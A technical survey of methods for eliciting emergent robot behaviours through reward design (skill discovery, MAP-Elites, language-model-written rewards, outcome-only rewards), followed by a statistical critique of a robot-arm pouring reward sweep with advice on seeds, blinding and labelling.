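A novelty reward rewards the robot for reaching states it has seldom visited. A simple version adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far and $\beta$ is a weight. By the hundredth visit, the bonus is a tenth of what it was at the first. (Robots almost never return to exactly the same state, so practical versions group similar states or reward the robot when a network predicts the next state badly.) Because the bonus fades, the robot may abandon an interesting behaviour once that behaviour becomes familiar, and the final policy may not retain it.

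Skill discovery deals with this by training one policy to do many things. The policy receives an extra input $z$, which stays the same throughout an episode, and each value of $z$ is a skill. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) introduced a method called DIAYN, in which a second network tries to infer the skill from the states the robot visits. The policy earns more when that inference is easy. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) gives the reward as

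$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, the reward is 0 when the network does no better than chance and log 4, or about 1.39, when it is certain and correct. A robot that froze in four different poses would earn the full reward without learning to go anywhere.

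*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) introduced DADS, which rewards skills for changing the robot's state in ways that are both predictable and different from one another. The objective is the mutual information between the skill and the next state $s'$, given the current state:

$$I(s'; z \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s' \mid s, z)}{p(s' \mid s)}\right]$$

This quantity is high when knowing the skill makes the next state much easier to predict. The true probabilities are unknown, so a network $q$ learns to predict the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward compares its prediction for the current skill with the average over $L$ skills drawn at random:

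$$r = \log \frac{q(s' \mid s, z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)}$$

If a movement is ten times as likely under the current skill as under an average one, the reward is log 10, or about 2.3. If it is equally likely under every skill, the reward is 0.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a skill at random and run the robot with it for an episode.
2. Train the prediction network on the movements that resulted.
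3. Use the updated network to compute a reward for each movement.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

*DADS* (Sharma, 2020) reports that, in simulation, a four-legged "ant" discovered galloping and skipping, a humanoid found several gaits, and a robotic hand found different ways to rotate an object.

In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) then ran the method on physical robots. They changed it to reuse old experience, which made it up to four times as efficient in simulation, and trained D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Training took about 300,000 steps and 20 hours over three days. The robot learned to stay upright within the first hour, developed a systematic gait after five or six hours, and could move reliably in different directions after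 about 16 hours. In 20 trials with randomly drawn skills, it travelled 2.17 metres in ten seconds on average and fell once. A planner could also chain the skills to steer the robot to a goal without further training.

The reward didn't specify a gait and the robot was given no demonstrations, so the gaits were emergent. Sharma and colleagues show them in photographs and videos but don't count the distinct ones. Some of their choices influenced the result. The prediction network received only the robot's horizontal position, so skills earned reward only if they took the robot to different places. Episodes ended when the robot tilted by more than about 25 degrees, which favoured staying upright. The cables and harness also restricted its movement, which the team thought had encouraged it to use several gaits.

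Training required people to help reset the robot, tighten its screws and sometimes replace motors. As the robot improved, it ran out of room in its four-metre-square pen, so the team enlarged the pen and cut episodes from 200 steps to 60. They stopped training while the reward was still rising.

Skill discovery tends to miss useful behaviours that make up a tiny part of what the robot can do, such as lifting a latch. DADS also offers little reward for skills with unpredictable results. Newer methods often reintroduce some human guidance. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* first trains a network on reference motions, then has the robot imitate and explore at the same time. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method that covers more of the state space partly by taking prior preferences from the user. Such guidance makes useful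 skills more likely, but it also accounts for part of what the robot learns.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search leaves the main score alone and changes which behaviours compete with each other. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015). The engineer chooses a descriptor, which is a measurement of how the robot behaves, and divides its range into cells. The algorithm then keeps the best controller it has found for each cell:

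$$x_c = \arg\max_{x\,:\,b(x) \in c} f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score of controller $x$, such as its speed, $b(x)$ is its descriptor and $c$ is a cell. The loop is short:

1. Generate some random controllers, run each one and record its score and descriptor.
2. Put each controller in the cell that matches its descriptor, keeping only the highest scorer in each cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its controller and make small random changes to the copy.
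4. Run the changed copy and find its cell.
5. If that cell is empty or holds a controller with a lower score, put the new one there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 3 until the computing budget runs out.

This search can find the canter that no energy weight selects. Suppose the score is how much the robot gets done, the descriptor is its energy use, and the cells cover 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9 units. The trot, canter and bound use 4, 6.2 and 8 units, so each has its own cell and none can displace the others. A poor controller can also survive in an otherwise empty cell and later produce a good one in another cell, which can help the search escape some local optima.

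In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret used MAP-Elites on a simulated six-legged robot, with speed as the score. The descriptor was the fraction of time each leg touched the ground, at five levels per leg, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After about 40 million simulated trials, the search had filled around 13,000 cells with different gaits, which the physical robot later used to recover from damage. The descriptor measures how these gaits differ, so readers don't have to judge the differences from videos.

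Forty million trials would be impractical on a physical robot, and random changes work less well on neural networks with many thousands of parameters. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) adapts quality-diversity search to learning in the real world. The method trains a model of how the robot moves, uses it to generate imagined trajectories for a sampled skill, and updates the policy on those trajectories.

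MAP-Elites finds variety only in the features its descriptor measures. If the descriptor records only leg contacts, two gaits that differ only in how the body sways fall in the same cell, and the algorithm keeps the faster one. Adding measurements to the descriptor can help, but each one multiplies the number of cells. Noise can also let a mediocre controller hold its cell against better ones after one lucky trial. Running the winners again exposes these cases.

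### Rewards written by language models

A language model can propose reward terms that the engineer would not have thought of. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues presented in 2023, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and Eureka trained a policy with each. Eureka then gave GPT-4 statistics on how the terms of the best program had behaved during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. Five rounds of this took 80 training runs. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

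By 2026, a coding agent could also run much of the work around the reward. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, used Anthropic's Claude to improve how a simulated four-legged robot walked on rough ground. Over more than 70 experiments on four graphics cards, the agent read the logs, formed a hypothesis, edited the code, launched new runs and stopped the ones that hung. The researchers set the broad direction, which included choosing the training methods to tune and suggesting that the agent consult published code.

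The agent took four reward terms from that published code, including one for a diagonal gait and one for left-right symmetry. Its first penalty settings were too harsh, and in the run it examined most closely, every episode ended with the robot's body hitting the ground. Moderate penalties worked much better. The best configuration had a velocity error of 0.263, and the robot lasted until the time limit in 97% of episodes. Repeat runs reproduced this result five times.

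Khandelwal and Gupta also report that the average reward rose about 16-fold, from 7–10 to 116. That number is hard to interpret because the agent changed the reward between runs, and a heavier weight on following commands raises the score of a robot that already follows them. The velocity error is a better measure because it means the same thing in every run.

Two of their runs used the same reward and terrain but different training methods, PPO and HIM. With PPO, the robot walked and its reward exceeded 60. With HIM, it stood still and its reward stayed below 10. The low score shows that standing still was a failure of training, not the best response to the reward. An agent that looked only at how long the robot stayed up would have missed this, because both robots survived most episodes.

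Tuning of this kind often makes behaviour less emergent. If a reward contains a term for a diagonal gait, the designer, whether a person or a language model, has specified the trot.

Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, used a language model to choose the goals too. Eureka needs someone to name the task, but CODE-SHARP builds up its own collection of skills. Each skill is a small program with a success test and a list of prerequisites. In a game world, for example, the program for making a stone pickaxe checks whether the player has wood, stone and a nearby table. If something is missing, it hands over to the skill that supplies it. The reward is

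$$R = \min\left(\frac{1}{\rho + \epsilon},\, 10\right) \times \mathbb{1}[\text{success}]$$

where $\rho$ is the current success rate of the skill being practised, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and the last factor is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Completing a skill that works a fifth of the time pays about 5, and no skill pays more than 10.

In each round, the language model proposes new skills and writes their code. A judge, which is also a language model, picks up to two that look correct, learnable and new. The system then trains a copy of the player with these skills added and keeps those whose success rate rises by at least five percentage points. A second loop rewrites existing skills, choosing those with low success rates more often, and keeps any version that works better.

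In AI2-THOR, a simulated household, the resulting policy had a median success rate of 66.7% over 98 human-defined tasks, while two earlier methods scored 0%. This took 2.5 million training steps and 100 rounds of proposals, with the language model running on two graphics cards. The experiments in simpler game worlds took 100 million steps each. Bornemann and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot, where checking for success is harder because the robot has to infer from its sensors facts that a game records directly, such as whether it is holding an object.

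Programs like these specify the goal but not the actions, so a new way of reaching it could still be emergent. The method will miss skills that are hard to describe in code, and the judge may reject a promising skill because it resembles an existing one or looks too difficult.

### Rewarding only the outcome

The last method takes guidance away. A typical reward for a robot arm combines success with hints about progress, such as the distance between the hand and an object. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, write this as

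$$r_t = \alpha\, I_{\text{success}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s_t,a_t)$$

where $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, each $\phi_i$ is a hint and $\alpha$ sets the balance. They set $\alpha$ to 1, so the hints disappeared. Every successful attempt earned 1 and every failed one earned 0, however the robot went about it.

They trained a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It first learned to copy demonstrations. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it made eight attempts at each situation, and training compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

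$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the algorithm has no difference to learn from, so it discards the group and tries another situation. Li and colleagues also made the model's choices more random during training and removed a penalty that would have kept the model close to its starting behaviour.

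In one simulated task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. All 1,000 demonstrations showed it grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can into place instead, and the success rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. The same thing happened in tasks where the robot had to place one object to the left or right of another. The team called the behaviour "pushcut", for "push-driven shortcut".

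The case for calling pushing new is quite strong in one respect, because the reward didn't mention it and the team knew what all the demonstrations for the task contained. But the model had already learned from a large and varied collection of robot data before it saw those demonstrations, and Li and colleagues don't report checking that collection for pushing. They also don't say how often the robot pushed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from pushing and how much from better grasping. They call pushing more efficient without comparing times. In their tests on real robot arms, average success rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, but those tests used other tasks.

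Pushing could spread because a successful push and a successful grasp both earn a reward of 1, so the one that succeeds more often is reinforced more. A bonus for closing the gripper around the can would probably have kept the robot grasping.

A robot learns nothing from an outcome reward until it succeeds at least once. Without task demonstrations, the model never succeeded on five test tasks, and reinforcement learning left its success rate at 0%. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000, from 28.2% to 50.4%. The starting success rate matters because it determines how often the robot has a success to learn from. If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success, as in the hardest task after 100 demonstrations, all eight attempts in a group fail about 91% of the time. With a 28% chance, all eight fail only about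 7% of the time. Besides the demonstrations, the training used eight data-centre graphics cards.

Success-only rewards are still used, for example in the problem setup of *PF-RL* (2026). Other researchers have added guidance back to get past the early failures. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists methods in which a learned model estimates how far the task has progressed and rewards each step forward. A model that learned to estimate progress from examples of grasping might reward pushing too little.

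The football robot is sometimes taken as another example of complex behaviour from a simple outcome, but its reward contained a good deal more than goals. The work appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2024, and the full game used these weights:

| Reward term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 1,000 |
| Conceding a goal (penalty) | 1,000 |
| Moving towards an opponent within one metre (penalty) | 1 |
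| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area (penalty) | 0.5 |
| Forward speed | 0.1 |
| Speed towards the ball | 0.05 |
| Staying upright | 0.02 |
| Force on the knees (penalty) | 0.01 |

The robot's final policy also built on earlier training. Haarnoja and colleagues first trained one policy to score and another to get up from the floor, the second with poses from the manufacturer's routine for getting up. They then trained a single policy by having it play against earlier copies of itself. It imitated the first two policies until it was good enough to continue without them. The three stages took 240 hours in total.

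Getting up was therefore not emergent, but several other behaviours were. The robot learned to turn by pivoting on a corner of its foot, although no reward term specified this. The physical robot turned at 2.85 radians per second, about four times as fast as with the manufacturer's controller, but less reliably. It fell in three of 13 turning trials, while the manufacturer's controller completed ten in a row.

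The team tested defending in a controlled experiment. When a stationary opponent had the ball, the robot first walked between the ball and its own goal in all ten trials. When the opponent stood away from the ball, the robot went straight to the ball in all ten. This is better evidence than a match highlight because only the opponent's position changed. The test shows that the robot responds to the opponent's position, but not which reward term taught it to. The penalty for conceding is the obvious candidate, but the penalty for approaching the opponent could also have discouraged a direct route. Retraining without each penalty in turn would help separate their effects.

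The team tried rewarding only goals scored and conceded, without the two pre-trained skills. The robot never learned to get up, and instead rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. With the full set of reward terms but no pre-trained skills, it got up and stood still. So removing the guiding reward terms produced a new way to score, but the agile football came from training with those terms and with the hardest skills learned in advance.

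### What should decide the choice

| Method | Training needed | Can the engineer trace a behaviour to one reward change? | Must the engineer know the target task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight grid | One run per configuration and seed | Yes, by comparing runs that differ in one weight | Yes |
| Random weights | As many runs as the engineer can afford | Only from patterns across many runs | Yes |
| DADS | One long run for many skills | No | No, but someone must choose what the skills should affect |
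| MAP-Elites | One search with up to millions of short trials | No | No, but someone must choose a score and a descriptor |
| Language-model rewards | Often dozens of runs | Only if the model changes one term at a time | Yes for Eureka, no for CODE-SHARP |
| Outcome only | One run per seed, after training a policy that sometimes succeeds | Yes, by comparing it with a run that keeps the guidance | Yes |

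If the engineer needs to know which reward change caused a behaviour, the safest plan is to change one weight or remove one term at a time and keep everything else the same, including the seeds. A language model can also do this. Khandelwal and Gupta's agent made single changes in one round of experiments and combined the best ones in the next. Skill discovery and MAP-Elites are a poor fit for this purpose because a single search produces many behaviours under the same rule.

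Training time often determines which method is practical. At 158 hours per run, testing ten reward configurations with five seeds each would take almost 11 months on one set of machines. One skill-discovery run might then be a better use of the time, even though its results are harder to explain. If a run takes 15 minutes, as for some simple walking robots, the same 50 runs take half a day, so a sweep is easily practical. MAP-Elites makes most sense when each trial is short and the simulator can run many at once.

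When the target task is known and the robot can already do it occasionally, rewarding only the outcome takes little effort to try. It leaves room for a solution like pushing, and the result can be compared with a second run that includes the usual hints. If the robot never succeeds, it first needs demonstrations, a pre-trained skill or some guidance. When the task is unknown, DADS and MAP-Elites can build a collection of behaviours for later use, but the engineer still has to guess which differences will matter. How much each leg touches the ground is a sensible descriptor for a robot that may have to work with a damaged leg, while body tilt would be more useful for one that will carry drinks.

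## Running a reward sweep and labelling what appears

An experiment with a simulated robot arm that pours liquid shows a full reward sweep, from choosing the weights to naming the results. In *Robotic Skill Diversification via Active Mutation of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, van Buuren, Giglio and colleagues (2025) trained the arm under 25 reward configurations and reported that four produced skills suited to tasks other than pouring. Van Buuren's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Exploring the Impact of PPO Cost Functions on Skill Mutation* (2025), lists the result for every configuration, so readers can check the paper's claims.

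### The pouring task and its 25 rewards

The simulated arm held a glass of liquid, which the simulator represented as particles. Nearby stood a container on a scale. The reward was

$$R = e^{-t/w_t}\, w_a A - w_e E$$

where $A$ is the amount of liquid in the container, worked out from the force on the scale, $t$ is the time spent so far and $E$ is the effort, measured from the torques in the joints. The team kept the accuracy weight $w_a$ fixed, because changing it had made training unstable, and varied the other two. The exponential factor shrinks the reward for liquid as time passes. A larger $w_t$ makes it shrink more slowly, so raising this weight relaxes the time pressure, whereas raising $w_e$ makes effort more expensive.

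van Buuren and colleagues present the method as mutation, by analogy with evolution: add Gaussian noise to the weights and see what grows. For this study they picked evenly spaced values by hand, which makes it an ordinary grid. The time weights were 1, 13, 25, 37 and 49, the effort weights were 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, and the baseline sat in the middle. (Real random draws would need a safeguard, because noise added to an effort weight of 0.30 can push it below zero, and the robot would then earn reward for wasting energy.)

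They trained three policies with PPO for each configuration and ran each policy ten times, which gave 75 policies and 750 trials. Then they sorted the policies by hand into those that did the original task, those that failed it but showed a pattern that might suit another task, and those with no use they could identify. They left out trials in which the robot was still pouring when time ran out. This may make the results look better than they are, since a robot that never finishes would normally count as failing.

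By their count, 16 configurations produced pouring, four produced skills for other tasks and five produced nothing identifiable.

### Rim cleaning, mixing and watering

In the fast pour the team describes, liquid first reached the container after about 2 seconds, and the scale reached its target at 5.5 seconds. A slow pour took about 7.5 seconds.

The "rim cleaner" held the glass at a steady height and drew it back towards the robot's base, drifting left and then right as it poured. The glass tilted much as it did in the slow pour, so the two behaviours differed mainly in the glass's path. The force on the scale fluctuated, peaked at about 5 seconds and settled slightly above the target. In other trials, some or all of the liquid landed outside the container. Van Buuren attributes the fluctuations to the glass touching the rim and moving the container, while the joint paper describes liquid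 landing on the edge. The label covers both scraping the rim with the glass and rinsing it, which are different skills. Contact could also have affected the reward, because the accuracy reward depended on the force on the scale rather than the number of particles in the container.

In "mixing", which the thesis calls "shaker", the glass oscillated from side to side as it drifted right. The liquid came out in bursts, so the force on the scale climbed in steps. The published example reached the pouring target with little spillage, but other trials overshot or spilled more. The team did not measure whether the shaking mixed the liquid. According to van Buuren, the policy issued commands only four times a second, so some of the jerkiness may come from this low rate.

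In the behaviour labelled "watering", the glass tipped about 20 degrees one way and then 20 degrees the other, twisting as it went. It began to pour outside the container and kept moving away until it was empty. The force on the scale jumped at 2.5 seconds and settled at about 1 newton, the weight of roughly 100 grams of water. This was below the target, which no trial of this behaviour reached.

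These measurements are good evidence that the movements differed, but not that any of them would clean, mix or water anything, because the team never tried them on those tasks. A proper test of rim cleaning would need a dirty rim and a measure of how clean it gets.

### What the grid of labels shows

The table below groups the labels in the thesis's grid by effort weight. Each row covers five configurations, one for each time weight. The last two columns overlap with the others because some configurations have two labels.

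| Effort weight | Pouring | Other skill only | Nothing identifiable | Any fast pouring | Any shaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The totals are 15, 5 and 5, against the reported 16, 4 and 5. The team probably counted one configuration labelled only "shaker" as pouring, since the shaking robot sometimes filled the container. This hardly affects the main result, but the configuration is a fifth of the supposed discoveries, and its category depends on whether it is judged by outcome or by style of movement.

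Fast pouring fits the reward well, appearing in four of the five configurations with no effort penalty and in none with the heaviest penalty, a weight of 0.60. Three of the five failures occurred at that weight. If the failures had fallen on the grid at random, three or more would have landed in that row about 4% of the time. Shaking showed no such trend. It was as common at a weight of 0.45 as at 0.15, even though the penalty was partly meant to discourage jittery movements.

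Six configurations carry two labels, such as "pouring, fast & shaker". Van Buuren explains that configurations received more than one label when their three training runs produced different behaviours. Those runs used the same reward and differed only in the seed, so the reward alone can't explain the behaviour.

Still, the grid suggests that the reward did influence behaviour. Of the 25 configurations, 19 have a single label. If a single label means that all three policies behaved alike, and a double label means that the three policies split evenly between the two behaviours, then shuffling the labels at random among all the policies would make all three match in only about one configuration. This comparison carries much weight only if the labels were assigned independently, and a person who knows that three videos come from the same reward may be inclined to give them the same label.

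### How small were the changes?

van Buuren concludes that "even minor adjustments" to the reward can produce a wide range of behaviours. The adjustments in this grid were not minor. The smallest change to the effort weight was half of its baseline value, and the largest removed the penalty or doubled it.

The time weights ran from 1 to 49 in equal steps, but the reward changed very unevenly between them. With time in seconds, liquid in the container at 5.5 seconds earned 0.4% of its full value at $w_t = 1$, 66% at 13, 80% at 25, 86% at 37 and 89% at 49. The lowest setting is practically a different task, because a normal fast pour would earn almost nothing, and the two highest settings are nearly the same task. Weights chosen to space the multiplier evenly would have covered the range better.

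The study shows that a wide sweep can produce varied behaviour. Showing sensitivity to small changes would require configurations close to the baseline, such as an effort weight of 0.29 or 0.31, and enough seeds to distinguish the effect from chance variation.

The configuration with $w_t = 25$ and $w_e = 0.15$ comes closest to supporting the stronger claim. It failed consistently, although both its neighbours, with effort weights of 0 and 0.30, poured. van Buuren infers that the reward is particularly sensitive in this region. But a lighter effort penalty can't make pouring a worse choice than failing to pour. If the baseline policy earns more reward than the failed one at an effort weight of 0.30, it also earns more at 0.15, because its reward for liquid is still at least as high and the penalty for any extra effort is halved. The failure therefore looks like a problem with training. Running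 the baseline policy under the failed configuration's reward would check this without retraining.

Watering probably has a similar explanation. It appeared in one configuration, with an effort weight of zero, where the reward depended only on how much liquid reached the container and how soon. Some fast policies in the study finished pouring in under three seconds, and any of them would probably have earned more reward in that configuration than watering did. If so, the robot had settled on a poor solution to the original task.

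The reward also has no spillage term, even though the team's definition of success included avoiding it. When the robot spills a drop, it loses only the reward that drop would have earned in the container. Van Buuren suggests adding a spillage penalty in future work, which would be a useful test of the discoveries because watering and rim cleaning both spill liquid. The missing term can't fully explain them, though, because all 25 configurations lacked it and most still learned to pour.

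van Buuren's own account of the failed runs is only half convincing. It says that heavier penalties made failures much more common, for two reasons: a robot that pays more for effort explores fewer energetic movements, and a robot under more time pressure has less reason to experiment late in a trial. The first reason fits the table. The second conflicts with the way the thesis talks about weights. It says that low weights on the time penalty gave fast pouring, which makes sense if "low" means a small $w_t$ and so strong time pressure. But then increasing the weight relaxes the pressure, and the robot has more reason to experiment late, not less. Reporting the multiplier at a fixed time, instead of the weight, would avoid this confusion.

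### The case for keeping failed policies

Van Buuren was most surprised that rim cleaning recurred in separate training runs. He argues that this makes it a "behavioral attractor" under some rewards and not a random artefact. The grid moderately supports this. Rim cleaning appears in two configurations, at opposite ends of the time range and with the two highest effort weights. The evidence that shaking is an attractor is stronger, since it appears in eight configurations, while watering appears in one.

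Recurrence is evidence that a behaviour isn't pure luck, but it can't distinguish a skill from a fault, because policies would also repeatedly exploit a badly modelled scale or an easy way to half-finish the task.

van Buuren and colleagues make a second argument, that researchers shouldn't throw away policies that fail the original task, because these may be good starting points for learning another. This is plausible and would be easy to test. A robot could learn to water a tray of plants starting from the watering policy, from the ordinary pouring policy and from scratch. If the watering policy doesn't save training compared with the pouring policy, its odd behaviour has added nothing.

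The argument grew out of earlier work on sawing, which Maessen, Prendergast and Peternel published in 2023 as *Robotic Skill Mutation in Robot-to-Robot Propagation During a Physically Collaborative Sawing Task*. There, the skill changed without any reward. One robot taught another by sawing with it, the learner then taught a third, and so on through a chain of 30 simulated robots. The researchers repeated each chain five times and measured features such as stroke length and the number of peaks in the movement.

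The stroke grew from 15 centimetres to 45, the limit set by the saw's length, over about six generations. This happened almost identically in all five repeats. The stiffness of the arm was much less repeatable, and in one repeat it followed a completely different pattern at the eighteenth step. Maessen and colleagues could therefore show which parts of the change were systematic. Comparing measurements across repeats is more informative than naming each result, and the pouring study had recorded the data needed to do this.

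Their claims about usefulness need more caution. They report that a rougher sawing motion used 11.3 kilojoules per cycle and a smoother one 33.3, and suggest that roughness saves energy. But the rough motion also took three seconds per cycle instead of two, so its lower speed may explain the saving. The units also look wrong. A saw with a 45-centimetre stroke travels about 0.9 metres per cycle, and using 33.3 kilojoules over that distance would take an average force of about 37,000 newtons, far more than these arms can produce.

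### What seeds do on their own

Seeds alone can produce differences as large as those in the pouring grid. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) used the same reward for every seed and got substantially different behaviours. Some policies for putting a peg in a hole learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but often failed on the real arm because it needed precise timing. The team now trains several seeds, adds noise to each policy's actions and keeps the policy that still succeeds most often. If they had trained only one policy under each of two rewards, they could easily have mistaken the drop-and-catch trick for an effect of the reward.

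Robots that learn from demonstrations vary in the same way. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports that four policies, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, started moving the physical arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials, although their errors on held-out data differed by only about 1%. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), two seeds of another method both tended to miss their first grasp at a ball, but one recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 trials and the other in 2 of 20. Someone who had trained only the first seed might have reported that the robot had learned to recover from mistakes.

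The same policy can also score differently when tested twice, which is why *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* compares the spread between seeds with the spread between repeat tests of one policy. A reward sweep also needs to measure the spread between reward configurations. The reward matters to the extent that policies from different configurations differ more than policies from the same configuration.

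A shuffling test can check whether policies from the same configuration share a label more often than they would by chance. The researcher counts the configurations that have three policies with the same label, then shuffles the 75 labels among the policies and counts again, repeating the shuffle a few thousand times. If the original count is higher than nearly all the shuffled counts, chance is unlikely to explain it. For measurements such as pouring time, the researcher can compare the variance between configurations with the variance within them.

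Comparisons between small groups of training runs can mislead, even when the difference looks statistically convincing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of a simulated running robot that differed only in the random seed. The team split the runs into two groups of five, and a standard test comparing the groups' averages gave p = 0.0016. That would normally count as strong evidence that the two groups had used different methods.

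*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports the same problem in a language model trained to decide when to interrupt a conversation. Training with two different rewards gave scores of 0.520 and 0.549, a gap no larger than the measured variation between seeds. Mendi and Bent warn that with one run per reward, a researcher can mistake this variation for an effect of the reward.

### How little a few runs prove

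Suppose that a reward produces a behaviour in a fraction $p$ of training runs. The chance of seeing it in all $n$ runs is $p^n$. The lower end of the usual exact 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all showing the behaviour | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 35 | 90% |

Three matching policies are therefore compatible with a reward that produces the behaviour in fewer than a third of runs. Likewise, the three failed runs at $w_t = 25$ and $w_e = 0.15$ are compatible with a reward under which up to 71% of runs succeed.

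Testing each policy ten times doesn't solve this. Ten successes in ten trials show that this policy succeeds at least 69% of the time, but they are little evidence of what the next seed would learn. Treating three policies with ten trials each as 30 independent successes would raise the bound to 88%, which is far too optimistic for a claim about the reward. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports three seeds separately, with 40 trials each. On one cylinder pick-and-place task, their final success rates were 82.5%, 85% and 92.5%.

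Three seeds per configuration are too few to show a difference between two rewards at the conventional 5% threshold. Even if a behaviour appears in all three runs under one reward and in none under the other, the standard exact test gives p = 0.10. With four seeds each, the same contrast gives p = 0.03. But a grid of 25 configurations contains 300 pairs, and at the 5% threshold about 15 of them could appear to differ by luck alone.

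Physical trials have the same limits. In *SRL-MPC* (2026), six robots navigated a shared space in 20 matched trials per method. The new method succeeded 25 percentage points more often, but the p-value was 0.125. That value corresponds to seven trials in which only one method succeeded, the new one in six of them.

Rare behaviours are also easy to miss. If a reward leads to watering in a fifth of runs, running three seeds will miss it about half the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 14 seeds. So a configuration labelled only "pouring" may well produce watering with another seed.

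For measured differences, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds, deciding on the smallest difference $\Delta$ that would matter, and working out the sample size from there. For matched pairs of runs, a standard approximation with a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

$$n \approx 7.8\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

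where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the runs in a pair. If $s$ is 2 seconds and the researcher cares about differences of 1 second in pouring time, the comparison needs about 31 pairs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give similar guidance for reinforcement learning and warn that the calculated error rates can be wrong when the data don't meet the test's assumptions. Policies that split into two distinct groups, such as pourers and shakers, are an obvious case.

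A researcher doesn't necessarily need more computing time. The pouring team could have split the same 75 training runs into two stages, with one run at each of the 25 configurations to find candidates and then ten new runs at each of the five most interesting. The second stage has to use new seeds and leave out the first-stage results, because selecting configurations for striking behaviour favours those that happened to get lucky seeds.

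### Labels that another person could reproduce

A researcher searching for unexpected behaviour can't write a complete list of labels in advance. With the two-stage design, the researcher can take the labels from the first stage and fix their definitions before looking at the second.

Good definitions describe the movement without assuming its purpose. "Rim cleaner" assumes a use, so a better definition would be "at least 30% of the liquid lands within a centimetre of the rim". A computer can check this because the simulator in the pouring study can output the position of every particle. Shaking could be defined as at least four changes of sideways direction while liquid is flowing, with each sideways movement longer than a set distance. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but choosing them early stops the researcher from adjusting them to fit the results. An "other" category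 leaves room for behaviours that appear only in the second stage.

Anyone judging a video shouldn't know which reward produced the behaviour. Van Buuren acknowledges that manual labelling left room for human bias. Someone who knows that a policy was trained without an effort penalty may expect a wild movement and see one. The remedy is to remove the reward weights from the file names, shuffle the clips and mix in some from the baseline. Large evaluations of physical robots already use blinding. RoboArena, for example, compared seven policies double-blind over 600 trials at seven institutions.

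At least two people should label each clip independently. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading if most clips show ordinary pouring, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two raters each label 70% of clips as pouring and 30% as something else, chance alone gives an expected agreement of 58%. If they actually agree on 80% of clips, kappa is only 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

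*RoboGaze* (2026) indicates how closely careful raters can agree. Two people independently annotated each of 914 robot clips. Their kappa was 0.74 for whether a clip contained a failure and 0.66 for the type of failure. Kappa for whether there was a failure fell from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. Naming a new skill is probably harder than spotting a failure, because the categories are less familiar. If two raters can't agree on which policies are rim cleaners, the definition needs more work before anyone counts them.

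### Vision-language models as labellers

van Buuren and colleagues propose that vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, could do the labelling in future. The attraction is obvious for a sweep with thousands of trials. The evidence so far supports using them for some jobs but not for recognising new skills without supervision.

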